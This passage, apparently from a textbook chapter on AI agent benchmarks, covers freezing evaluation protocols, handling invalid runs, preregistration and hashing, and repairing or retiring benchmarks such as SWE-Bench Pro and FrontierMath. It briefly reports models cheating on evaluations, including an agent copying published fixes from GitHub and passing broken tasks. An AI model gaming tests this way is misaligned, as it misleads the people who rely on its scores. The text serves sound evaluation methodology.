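In a failure benchmark, the wrong grading rule can hide failures as well as inflate success. If configuration 11 crashes before the agent reaches the payment step and the grader records "no violation", the benchmark counts an invalid run as safe. Suppose 100 runs of configuration 11 produce 12 violations, 70 safe results and 18 invalid runs. The violation rate is 14.6% among valid runs, but it could have been anywhere from 12% to 30% if all the runs had finished. Designers should report that range and the number of invalid runs for each configuration. If configuration 11 crashes far more often than 00, 10 and 01, the interaction may be causing the crashes.

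Whether to repeat an invalid run depends on what caused it. A server outage has nothing to do with the tested system, so a rerun is reasonable. A timeout may occur because two agents keep sending work back to each other, and the benchmark should count that as a failure. Designers need to set these rules before they see the results. Morla and colleagues excluded a whole group of runs whenever a rate limit cut collection short. They dropped four groups under this rule and listed them with their counts, so readers can see what is missing.

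## Freezing the evaluation protocol

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed by a factor of more than twenty depending on a single rule for counting cheating. Every benchmark depends on many such rules, and designers who freeze the protocol settle them before seeing the results.

### How choosing afterwards creates false results

A designer who can choose between two graders, two rules for invalid runs and five definitions of a violation has 20 ways to analyse the same runs. If two changes to an agent don't interact, but each analysis has an independent 5% chance of showing an interaction anyway, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, the same as for the twenty configurations in the first section.

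In practice the analyses overlap because they use the same runs. For one-sided tests whose results have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to about 34%, still almost seven times the 5% that readers would expect from a single analysis.

A designer who reports all 20 analyses can correct for their number by requiring each to reach the 0.25% level instead of the 5% level. But a one-sided test that detects a real interaction 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only about 37% of the time at the 0.25% level. A designer who chooses one analysis in advance doesn't need the correction and keeps the 80% detection rate.

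### What the protocol has to fix

| Item | What to write down | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | The exact list, with tracks and provenance tiers | Dropping a hard group of instances improves every score |
| Model versions | The full version name and the dates of the runs | A company can attach a familiar name to a new version |
| Prompts | The full wording for every component | Small changes in wording can change what a model does |
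| Harness | The code version, and what the model sees and remembers | The same model can score differently if it sees or remembers something else |
| Tools | Each tool, its version and its stored data at the start | A memory left over from another run can make a solo run fail |
| Budgets | Limits on steps, time, words and money | A longer time limit can help strong models and hurt weak ones |
| Number of runs | Runs per configuration, and how to combine them | A failure that occurs in 5% of runs shows up at least once in 40% of sets of ten |
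| Grader | The code, or the judge model and its prompt | Two judges can disagree about the same output |
| Failure criterion | The requirement that a violation breaks | Bob's use of the BoA account is a failure only if somebody ruled it out |
| Exclusions | Which runs are invalid, and when to repeat or stop | Discarding crashed runs can hide failures |
| Metrics | The scores, and whether to pool tiers | Pooling can reverse a ranking |
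| Analysis | The tests, the thresholds and the comparisons they cover | A result can be significant in one analysis and not in another |

Prompts can greatly affect scores. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,080 questions, including some with no supported answer, for which the correct response was "I don't know". Changing only the prompt moved the share of correct responses by as much as 16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B, which got 35% right with the standard prompt.

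The harness can also change a score. Suppose a host tests every company's models in one standard harness, and a model scores 60%. The same model scores 90% in its developer's own harness, which better manages the information the model sees during a long task.

A model's score with a standard harness allows comparison with other models, while its score with its developer's harness shows what it can do with help from that software. Both scores are valid, so without a rule fixed in advance, anyone could quote whichever suited their argument. A system-level benchmark also has to state whether the harness is part of the test or part of the system being tested. If a company deploys its model with its own harness, testing with a standard one may miss failures that customers will see, or find some that they won't.

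The choice of analysis can determine whether a result counts as statistically significant. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal et al., 2026) tests agents in software where information changes during a task. In one experiment, the limit on an insurance policy changes after the agent reads it but before the agent approves a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in 1 of 10 cases when it got no further information, and in 9 of 10 when the screen showed the current policy again. The *p*-value was 0.008 in the test registered for this experiment, but 0.078 after a correction for twelve tests across the paper. The researchers chose which twelve to include only after seeing these results, so they rightly keep the registered test as the main one and present the correction as a check.

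### What published papers leave out

Readers often can't find these items even after results are reported. The audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same software-repair benchmark. The reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

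One audit covered eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks and four on older benchmarks without agents. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for what it disclosed in each of five areas: the benchmark's version, the harness, the settings used to query the model, the cost, and the types of failure. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the others.

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models. None fully identified its *container image*, the packaged copy of the software in which the agent runs. Several named the image, but maintainers can later attach the same name to different contents. A hash of the image would identify it exactly. Only two of the twelve papers fully disclosed the settings used to query the models.

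One person scored all the papers in a single pass, and some scores were close calls. The original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness because it tests models directly and describes no agent harness. Another auditor might have marked that area as not applicable and left it out of the average. The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 is therefore approximate, but the two complete absences don't depend on such judgements. Even full disclosure would not show that the choices were made before the results were known, so designers need a procedure that shows this.

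### The procedure

1. Develop the prompts, harness and grader on instances that won't count. Meng and colleagues used 120 development questions for this and kept the other 1,080 for the test.
2. Write the specification, including what each possible result will mean. Kadu and colleagues wrote their interpretations as templates before the runs, and fixed rules then selected the one to publish.
3. Hash the specification, the data, the code and the container image.
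4. Deposit the hashes, and if possible the specification itself, with somebody who records the date. Registries such as AsPredicted and OSF do this for scientific studies.
5. Run the test with software that stops if anything has changed. Kadu and colleagues' program compares hashes for 29 locations in their code repository and rejects a run if any differ.
6. Store every raw output and grade from the stored copies. Meng and colleagues applied a strict and a lenient reading of the same answers in this way, without new runs that might have come out differently.
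7. Log every later change with its date, its reason and the results the designers had already seen.

A specification also needs a stopping rule, because designers without one could stop early when the results looked good and continue when they didn't. One of Kadu and colleagues' experiments had completed only 21 of its 51 planned runs by the registered cutoff, and they drew no conclusion from it.

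The two EnvOS tasks also show why exclusions have to be in writing. In some runs, the planned change never occurred because the agent didn't reach the step that triggers it. The protocol for the insurance task counted these runs as failures, while the protocol for a clinic-booking task replaced them. Both rules are defensible, but a designer who was free to switch between them could raise or lower the failure rate.

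### What a hash proves

SHA-256 is a standard method of producing 256-bit hashes, which are long enough to prevent someone from preparing two files with the same hash. A matching hash is therefore excellent evidence that a file hasn't changed, but it shows little else.

| Claim | Does the hash prove it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the one the designer hashed | Yes | |
| The file existed before the results | Only with a date that the designer can't alter | An outside registry |
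| No earlier run took place | No | Instances or models that didn't exist at the time |
| There was only one specification | No | A public registry that lists them all |
| The runs followed the specification | No | Stored outputs, logs and a repeat by someone else |

The third row is the most important for AI benchmarks. Researchers register a medical trial before the patients' results exist, but a benchmark designer can query a language model at any time. The designer can therefore run the whole test, keep the version that worked, and then hash it.

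In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) uses a strict version of the lock. He writes the hash of each specification into the file's header and marks that version in git. Software recomputes the hash at every change and rejects the change if the result doesn't match the hash in the header. The owner of a repository can still edit the file, update the hash and rewrite the history, so Zhang's claim that the lock makes a quiet change of criteria impossible is too strong. The lock prevents accidents and careless edits, but a sceptical reader would also want a dated copy that the owner doesn't control.

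### Four designs from 2026

| Design | What the designers fix | What nobody can use before the freeze | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Physical Worlds | Predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts | Nothing | Earlier runs and repeated rounds |
| Know2Guess | Data, prompts, settings, grader and analysis code | Nothing | Earlier runs, and flaws in the frozen data |
| Preregistration for the next model | The full analysis and a rule for choosing the model | The model | Results may be specific to one model |
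| LLM Olympiad | Tasks, scoring, harness and submissions | The tasks, for competitors | Nobody has run one |

Dong Zhang's *Parallel Physical Worlds* tests whether models can work out the physics of an imaginary world from everyday descriptions. In one world, a push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration. Three models each made five attempts in each of three worlds. The software stopped whenever a company's server returned a different model version from the one specified.

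Locking predictions in advance makes wrong ones visible. In the hardest world, everything measurable shrinks by 1% a second. The prediction in the locked file was that models would most often go wrong there by inventing a hidden quantity such as energy, but this happened in only one of the eight attempts that failed to find the rules.

But the headline results for the other two worlds come from a later round, where an extra paragraph in the prompt raised the pass rate in both. The paper discloses this change, and each round had its own locked file, but locking the protocol within each round doesn't limit how many rounds can be run.

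A frozen grader can still be unreliable, which is why Dong Zhang calls preregistration "a floor and not a ceiling". Two language models judged every answer, and a person settled their disputes in any world where they disagreed on more than 25% of outputs. This happened in all three worlds. The OpenAI judge matched the human verdict in 14 of 17 disputes in one world and 2 of 12 in another.

In Know2Guess, Meng and colleagues hashed their data, code and settings before scoring the test. They accepted a run only if its data matched the frozen hash and its answers covered exactly the 1,080 test questions. When a software incompatibility spoiled part of a run, they discarded the partial output and restarted from the first question. These checks stop anyone from quietly dropping questions or combining the good parts of several runs.

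The frozen data still contained a shortcut. A simple program that looks only at words and letter patterns could tell the unanswerable questions from the others with an AUC of 0.98. Meng and colleagues reported this themselves and warn that a high score doesn't prove that a model knows the limits of its knowledge. Freezing keeps such flaws in place, so designers should look for shortcuts in the development data before they freeze the benchmark.

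*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to address the problem of earlier runs. *P-hacking* means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Under the proposal, researchers would develop their analysis on current models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards. The rule for which models are suitable has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply.

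To test the idea, they used two tasks in which the effect doesn't exist. In the first, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and almost certainly none were. In the second, models had to say which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models. A combination counted as a "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. They then registered the procedure and applied it to six models released later.

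| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks across all 20 models | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |
| Usable results that were hacks | 12% | 24% |

In the registered test, 6 of the 7 hacks that worked on the last model before registration failed on the first model after it.

The last row of the table, calculated from the results they publish, gives a baseline for these figures. Hacks on the diary task carried over to the next model 27% of the time, but 24% of all diary results were hacks anyway. As Thomas and colleagues argue, searching for a hack on the old model therefore gained the researcher almost nothing. On the reviews, searching roughly doubled the chance of a hack on the next model, from 12% to 26%. But the protocol doesn't remove false effects that arise by chance. The diary threshold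 is low enough that a fair coin would reach it in about 31% of sets of 100 tosses. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached 59%, the rate Thomas and colleagues give for significance at the 5% level.

Simply waiting for a better model wouldn't give the same protection. Four of the six later models still had at least one combination that produced a hack, and a researcher who hadn't committed to an analysis could have searched for it. The median wait between registration and the next suitable release is also short, at about ten days. In a separate analysis, Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the diary data and found that the next model detected them about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

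Changing the model changes a component of the system, so a failure that disappears with a new model may have been real with the old one. Testing with a new model therefore suits claims that should hold across models, such as that a certain kind of shared memory tends to cause failures. To test a claim about one deployed system, the designer needs new instances instead of a new model.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an annual exam in which the tasks, and even the types of task, stay secret until scoring. Competitors would submit their models or systems first. The organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, run every entry in the same harness, and release the tasks, code and results afterwards. They would also publish their retry rules in advance, for example that they repeat a run only once, and only after a temporary infrastructure fault.

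Freezing also guards against competitors choosing their best version of a model by its benchmark scores. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model on one public leaderboard before releasing the best. In an Olympiad, a team can still try many versions on its own tests, but it can't use exam scores to choose between them. This protection is weaker for models that run on their companies' servers, because the organisers can't see whether a company changes the model or adds hidden tools during the exam. Cruz and Aji would report those entries separately.

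They also argue that with a single harness, differences in scores reflect differences between models. But a common harness only gives every model the same rules, and it may suit some models better than others. The proposal includes a separate track for whole systems, in which the organisers control and log access to tools. A benchmark for system-level failures would belong in that track.

### Who writes the frozen cases

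If the same people write the test cases and the grader, they may overlook the same problems in both. Kadu and colleagues looked for such gaps by corrupting the records of finished runs. For example, they might alter a timestamp so that the insurance policy appears to change before the agent has seen the old limit. The evaluator should not count such a run. They ran three of these challenges, which differed in who designed the cases and who built the records.

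| Challenge | Who designed the cases | Who built the records | Corrupted records caught | Corrupted records accepted | Valid records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | A separate model that could read the code | The same model | 15 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 0 of 10 |
| Rule-only | GPT-6, from the written rules and record format | Kadu and colleagues | 24 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 10 |
| External | A Gemini agent, from the rules, format and 15 sample records | The same agent | 25 of 39 | 12 of 39 | 3 of 16 |

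In the second and third challenges, the evaluator gave no verdict on two of the corrupted records.

The evaluator did best in the rule-only challenge, where its developers built the records themselves and only 36 of the 56 proposed cases reached the final test. It did much worse when an outside agent wrote both the cases and the program that produced them, accepting 31% of the corrupted records. The 95% interval of 19% to 46% is valid only for independent cases, and these weren't independent because the agent derived them all from one base record per task. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the agent's expected verdicts, so some of the apparent misses may be mistakes in the challenge. They kept the original scores and reported the disputes beside them, which is better than removing the disputed cases after seeing the outcome.

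The evaluator was still far better than a simple check of the logs, which caught 4 of the same 39 records. But a designer who had run only the rule-only challenge would have reported that the evaluator accepted no corrupted records. None of the three challenges involved an independent team of people, which would be a stronger test. Designers can run such a test by freezing the grader and then asking outsiders who have seen only the written rules to supply new cases, with the expected verdict for each.

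### Failures that nobody foresaw

A frozen protocol counts only the failures that its criterion describes. This is a serious objection to freezing, because system-level failures are often unforeseen. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, a protocol that scored each agent only on its own task would have missed the coordination between agents.

Designers can still look for other failures after freezing the protocol if they report them under a separate label. Results from analyses in the frozen protocol are *confirmatory*, and results from anything tried later are *exploratory*. Kadu and colleagues put their exploratory findings in an appendix and leave them out of the confirmatory tests. Thomas and colleagues treat the first model released after registration as confirmatory and the next five as exploratory. Dong Zhang found that one of his judges was citing forbidden words that didn't appear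 in the answers, and he could report this without changing the pass criteria.

Labeling a finding as exploratory works only if readers respect the label, and a dramatic transcript can attract more attention than the main result. An exploratory finding has no known false-positive rate, because nobody can count all the analyses a designer might have tried. Designers can help by stating how many traces they searched and what they were looking for.

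They can also test the finding properly. Suppose the designer of the bank example reads the stored traces and notices that agents sometimes tell Bob the balance of an account he can't use. The designer can publish this at once as an exploratory finding, then write a criterion for it, freeze a second protocol, and run that protocol on reserve instances that no agent has seen.

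## Correcting and retiring a frozen benchmark

Designers often discover errors in a frozen benchmark only after they have published results. The benchmark will keep measuring the wrong thing unless they correct the errors, but they already know which systems will gain from the corrections. If two systems each lose five tasks to faulty tests, with no tasks in common, designers who inspect only the first system's failures will raise its score by five tasks and leave the second's unchanged, even though every correction is right.

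The best-documented corrections are to coding and mathematics benchmarks, whose maintainers have published what they changed and why. These benchmarks don't test for system-level failures.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

In SWE-bench, released in 2023, an agent reads a description of a real fault in an open-source Python project and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The hidden tests come from the fix that the project's developers had already made. OpenAI later had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review.

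That review missed many errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

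The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them, not to the whole benchmark. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks it did not choose may contain more. If no system could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further progress.

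OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the published fix or the exact task text for some tasks. This is good evidence of exposure to the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much that exposure raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes a possible strategic motive for this, since leaked answers can make a company's rivals look better.

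SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that the best models solved 23% of the benchmark's tasks at its release, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. Software had first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks.

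A system can pass a task that has been judged broken. The best system's score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks remained after excluding those the first review judged broken, and 482 after excluding those the second did. The system must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Some had tests too weak to reject an incomplete patch. On others, the system may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the published fix.

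### Repairing the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan, Da and colleagues published the repaired version in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* in October 2026. They list their affiliations as Scale AI and Reflection AI. Scale AI released the original benchmark, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and Jeff Da is an author of both papers. The team has an interest in showing that the benchmark is still useful after OpenAI withdrew its support, and the paper has no statement of interests. The team released the tasks and the grade for every run, so others can check the work.

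After two earlier rounds of repair, they ran two audits on all 731 tasks.

- In the *artifact audit*, a language-model agent compared each instruction with the hidden tests and the developers' own patch, without running anything. It flagged 161 tasks, for example where a test checked something that the instruction never stated.
- In the *failure audit*, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task, each in two harnesses. A language model then judged whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new.

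In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The instruction was to fall back on the name of the application's folder, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Such defects are easiest to see when a capable agent writes a reasonable patch and the test rejects it.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. They could repair an instruction but could not change a hidden test to match it. Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. The rule also prevents maintainers from redefining a correct answer to fit what a particular agent wrote. In the Mac task, the engineers kept the test and added to the instruction that the ".app" ending must be removed. An instruction had to state every behaviour the tests check, but not how the developers' patch achieves it. If the fault lay in the tests, the engineers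 usually removed the task. This is cautious, but it may disproportionately remove tasks that are hard to test well.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' patch, then tried to solve the task from the repaired instruction. The repair stayed only if this engineer's patch passed the hidden tests. This blind check works well for finding missing information, but it can't detect an instruction that gives too much away, because the engineer would pass more easily. One successful patch also doesn't show that the tests accept every correct patch.

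V2 has 642 tasks, after the team removed 89 from the benchmark. The team repaired 391 of the 642, and for 223 of those it changed only the grading files.

The failure audit could favour the two models it used, because both also appear in the published ranking. For example, it was less likely to catch an unfair failure that affected only Gemini. The 39 tasks that only this audit flagged equal 6% of the final set, while the top seven systems are within 5 points of each other. Dan and colleagues reduced this risk with the artifact audit and a final review of the whole set, which don't select tasks based on whether a system failed them. Maintainers can reduce it further by including failures from every ranked system in the failure audit.

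They should also audit successes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, had an agent read each passing patch and write new tests for requirements the patch might violate. They kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second agent rejected tests for behaviour the task didn't request. Across five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) failed a new test, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

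An audit of successes can only lower scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked at tasks that a model often failed, so its corrections would mostly raise scores. Some of the 34.4% may be debatable, because language models decided what each task required. Auditors should also run a test written for one system's patch on every other system's patch, or the audit will penalise whichever system it examined most closely. Yao and colleagues do this in a cheaper version of their method, which found 72.4% of the violations at 15.4% of the cost on three of the benchmarks.

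### Comparing scores across versions

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of V2, 19 points more than the best score OpenAI reported for the original. Dan and colleagues don't publish scores on both versions for the same systems, so readers can't tell how much of the rise comes from better agents. Several other changes affect the comparison:

- **Removed tasks.** If the system that solved 587 of the original tasks had failed all 89 that the team removed, the removal alone would raise its score to 91%. If it had solved all 89, its score would fall to 78%.
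- **Repaired instructions.** Dan and colleagues examined 27 repairs in detail. Every earlier configuration had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.
- **A closed network.** One model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up, so this change lowers scores.

Maintainers can separate progress from the effect of the revision by running an old system on the new version:

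new system on V2 − old system on V1 = (new system on V2 − old system on V2) + (old system on V2 − old system on V1).

The first bracket measures the improvement between systems, and the second measures the revision's effect on the old system. It is better to measure that effect on several old systems, because a repair may help some more than others.

The same problem arises with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's earlier article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave a known error rate of 2% and a cautious assumption of 10%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark. Only twelve problems are public, so few outsiders could have noticed the errors.

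According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), model rankings stayed similar after the corrections, but all scores rose. In the hardest tier, Epoch corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 errors had made the grader reject correct answers, a perfect system would have scored 62% on the first version and 100% on the second.

Access to the questions can also bias a repair. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and can see the statements and solutions for all but 50 of those. OpenAI could report errors that lower its own models' scores, while its competitors can't check the problems for errors that affect theirs. There is no evidence that it did so, but a maintainer should record who reported each error.

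### A procedure for changes

These cases suggest the following procedure.

1. Log every suspected defect with its date, evidence and source. As with amendments to a preregistered protocol, note which results the maintainers had already seen.
2. Write down what counts as a defect and which repairs are allowed. Reviewers should examine passes and failures from every system, plus a random sample of instances, without knowing which system produced each output.
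3. Collect the repairs into a new version with its own number, and freeze it.
4. Rescore stored outputs if only the grading changed. If the systems would have seen or done something different, run them again.
5. Run several older systems on both versions and publish the differences.
6. Keep the old version and its results available, with a list of known defects.

| What changed | Is rescoring enough? | Example |
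|---|---|---|
| Grading software | Yes | SWE-Bench Pro's old grader failed 44 runs because the agent had edited a file that the tests also change |
| Answer key | Yes | A corrected answer to a FrontierMath problem |
| List of instances | Yes, from the result for each instance | The 89 tasks removed from SWE-Bench Pro |
| Instruction | No | The added rule about ".app" |
| Tools, network or time limit | No | Blocking GitHub |

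Every score must include the benchmark's version number. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair by another team, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which revised 102 tasks, so "a score on SWE-Bench Pro" could refer to at least three different benchmarks.

### When a benchmark is spent

The most obvious sign is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable at a lower level, they call it stagnated, and better models may separate again. They measure how tightly the top five models cluster with the index

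*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / SE.

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. An index near 1 means the gap between the two scores is small compared with chance variation. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks studied were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often.

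The index depends heavily on the sample size used to calculate the standard error. To prevent very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself. For V2, where the top five scores run from 99.4% to 95.6%, this gives an index of about 0.47, or moderate saturation. With the actual 642 tasks, the index is practically zero. The ordinary confidence intervals are easier to interpret, and they show that V2 can still separate first place from fifth, but not first from second.

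Akhtar and colleagues found no clear sign that keeping test data private delays saturation, but this is weak evidence because they studied only four private benchmarks. Secrecy also can't prevent saturation caused by real improvements in systems.

Exposure is another reason to retire a benchmark, and can occur long before scores reach the ceiling. A change in the gap between public and hidden scores may be a sign of exposure, as on ARC-AGI. If only the hidden instances have leaked, the host can replace them with reserve instances, but new instances won't help if systems have learned the whole type of task.

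Maintainers sometimes extend a benchmark's life by selecting its hardest tasks. V2 has a Hard track of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families failed, and scores on it range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Some of those failures were due to chance, so the systems used to select the tasks will look weaker than they are unless they are scored on new runs.

A saturated benchmark still has uses. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must run a published study's code and report a result. When agents approached perfect scores, the researchers found errors in 15 of the benchmark's 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter these problems.

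On the corrected version, the best agent solved all 39 tasks, but which harness scored higher still depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in the CORE-Agent harness and 82.1% in OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 84.6% in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode, but in a third harness the same increase raised its score by only 2.6 points.

Dan and colleagues recommend using V2 as a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. If nearly every recent system solves a task and an updated product fails it, the developer should investigate. But a system that fails each task 1% of the time will fail about six of the 642 tasks in a full run by chance, so developers should repeat the failed tasks before looking for a cause. Developers can retest known system-level failures in the same way after updating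 a prompt, memory or tool, but passing only shows that the old failures haven't returned.

### Scoring a benchmark's own risks

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, present BenchRisk, a method for scoring how well designers have guarded against such problems. They read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users, with 196 possible safeguards. Each problem has a severity *s* between 0 and 1, and a likelihood that starts at 1. If safeguard *i* cuts the severity by a share *a<sub>i</sub>* and the likelihood by a share *b<sub>i</sub>*, the benchmark earns

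*s* − *s* ∏<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*)(1 − *b<sub>i</sub>*)

points. For example, letting developers run a benchmark without limit has a severity of 0.8. Restricting those runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, which earns 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points in five areas and rescale each total to run from 0 to 100.

The benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, where 24 of the 26 scored 28 or less. The exceptions were AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, with 52. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9. Academics, who have good reasons to publish their data, created most of the low-scoring benchmarks.

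The scores are structured opinions rather than measurements. When five of the researchers scored one benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 safeguards (κ = 0.53). Some of the researchers also helped create three of the scored benchmarks, including AILuminate, which came first overall. The formula gives full credit to each of two safeguards even when both block the same route. BenchRisk is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a ranking, and a high score doesn't rule out a faulty answer key.

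### Repairing a system-level benchmark

The advice to log defects, number versions and keep old results applies directly to system-level benchmarks, but the rule about repairing instructions does not, because missing information may be the failure being tested. In the flight-booking example from the first section, one agent left out the departure city and the other filled in the wrong one. A maintainer who treated the omission as a defect and added the city would remove the failure from the benchmark. Maintainers should repair information that the test gives to the system, but not information that the components pass to each other.

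Coding benchmarks also have a simple check after a repair. In V2, the developers' patch passes every task and an empty patch fails every one. For a system-level failure, the equivalent is to rerun all four configurations several times each and confirm that 11 still fails while 00, 10 and 01 still pass. A tester who doesn't know the expected verdicts could grade these runs from the written requirement, much as the second engineer did for V2.

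Even a routine repair can remove a real interaction between components from a benchmark. In 13 of Dan and colleagues' runs, an agent rebuilt part of a project with the program version its harness supplied, and the grader crashed because it used a different version. In a coding benchmark, this mismatch is a fault in the test environment. But if the two versions belonged to two parts of a deployed product, the crash would be a system-level failure, and making the versions match would remove it from the benchmark.

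Maintainers can't always rerun the old system, because companies withdraw models. A failure may depend on the model, so maintainers should keep the old result under the old model's name and label the instance again for the new one.
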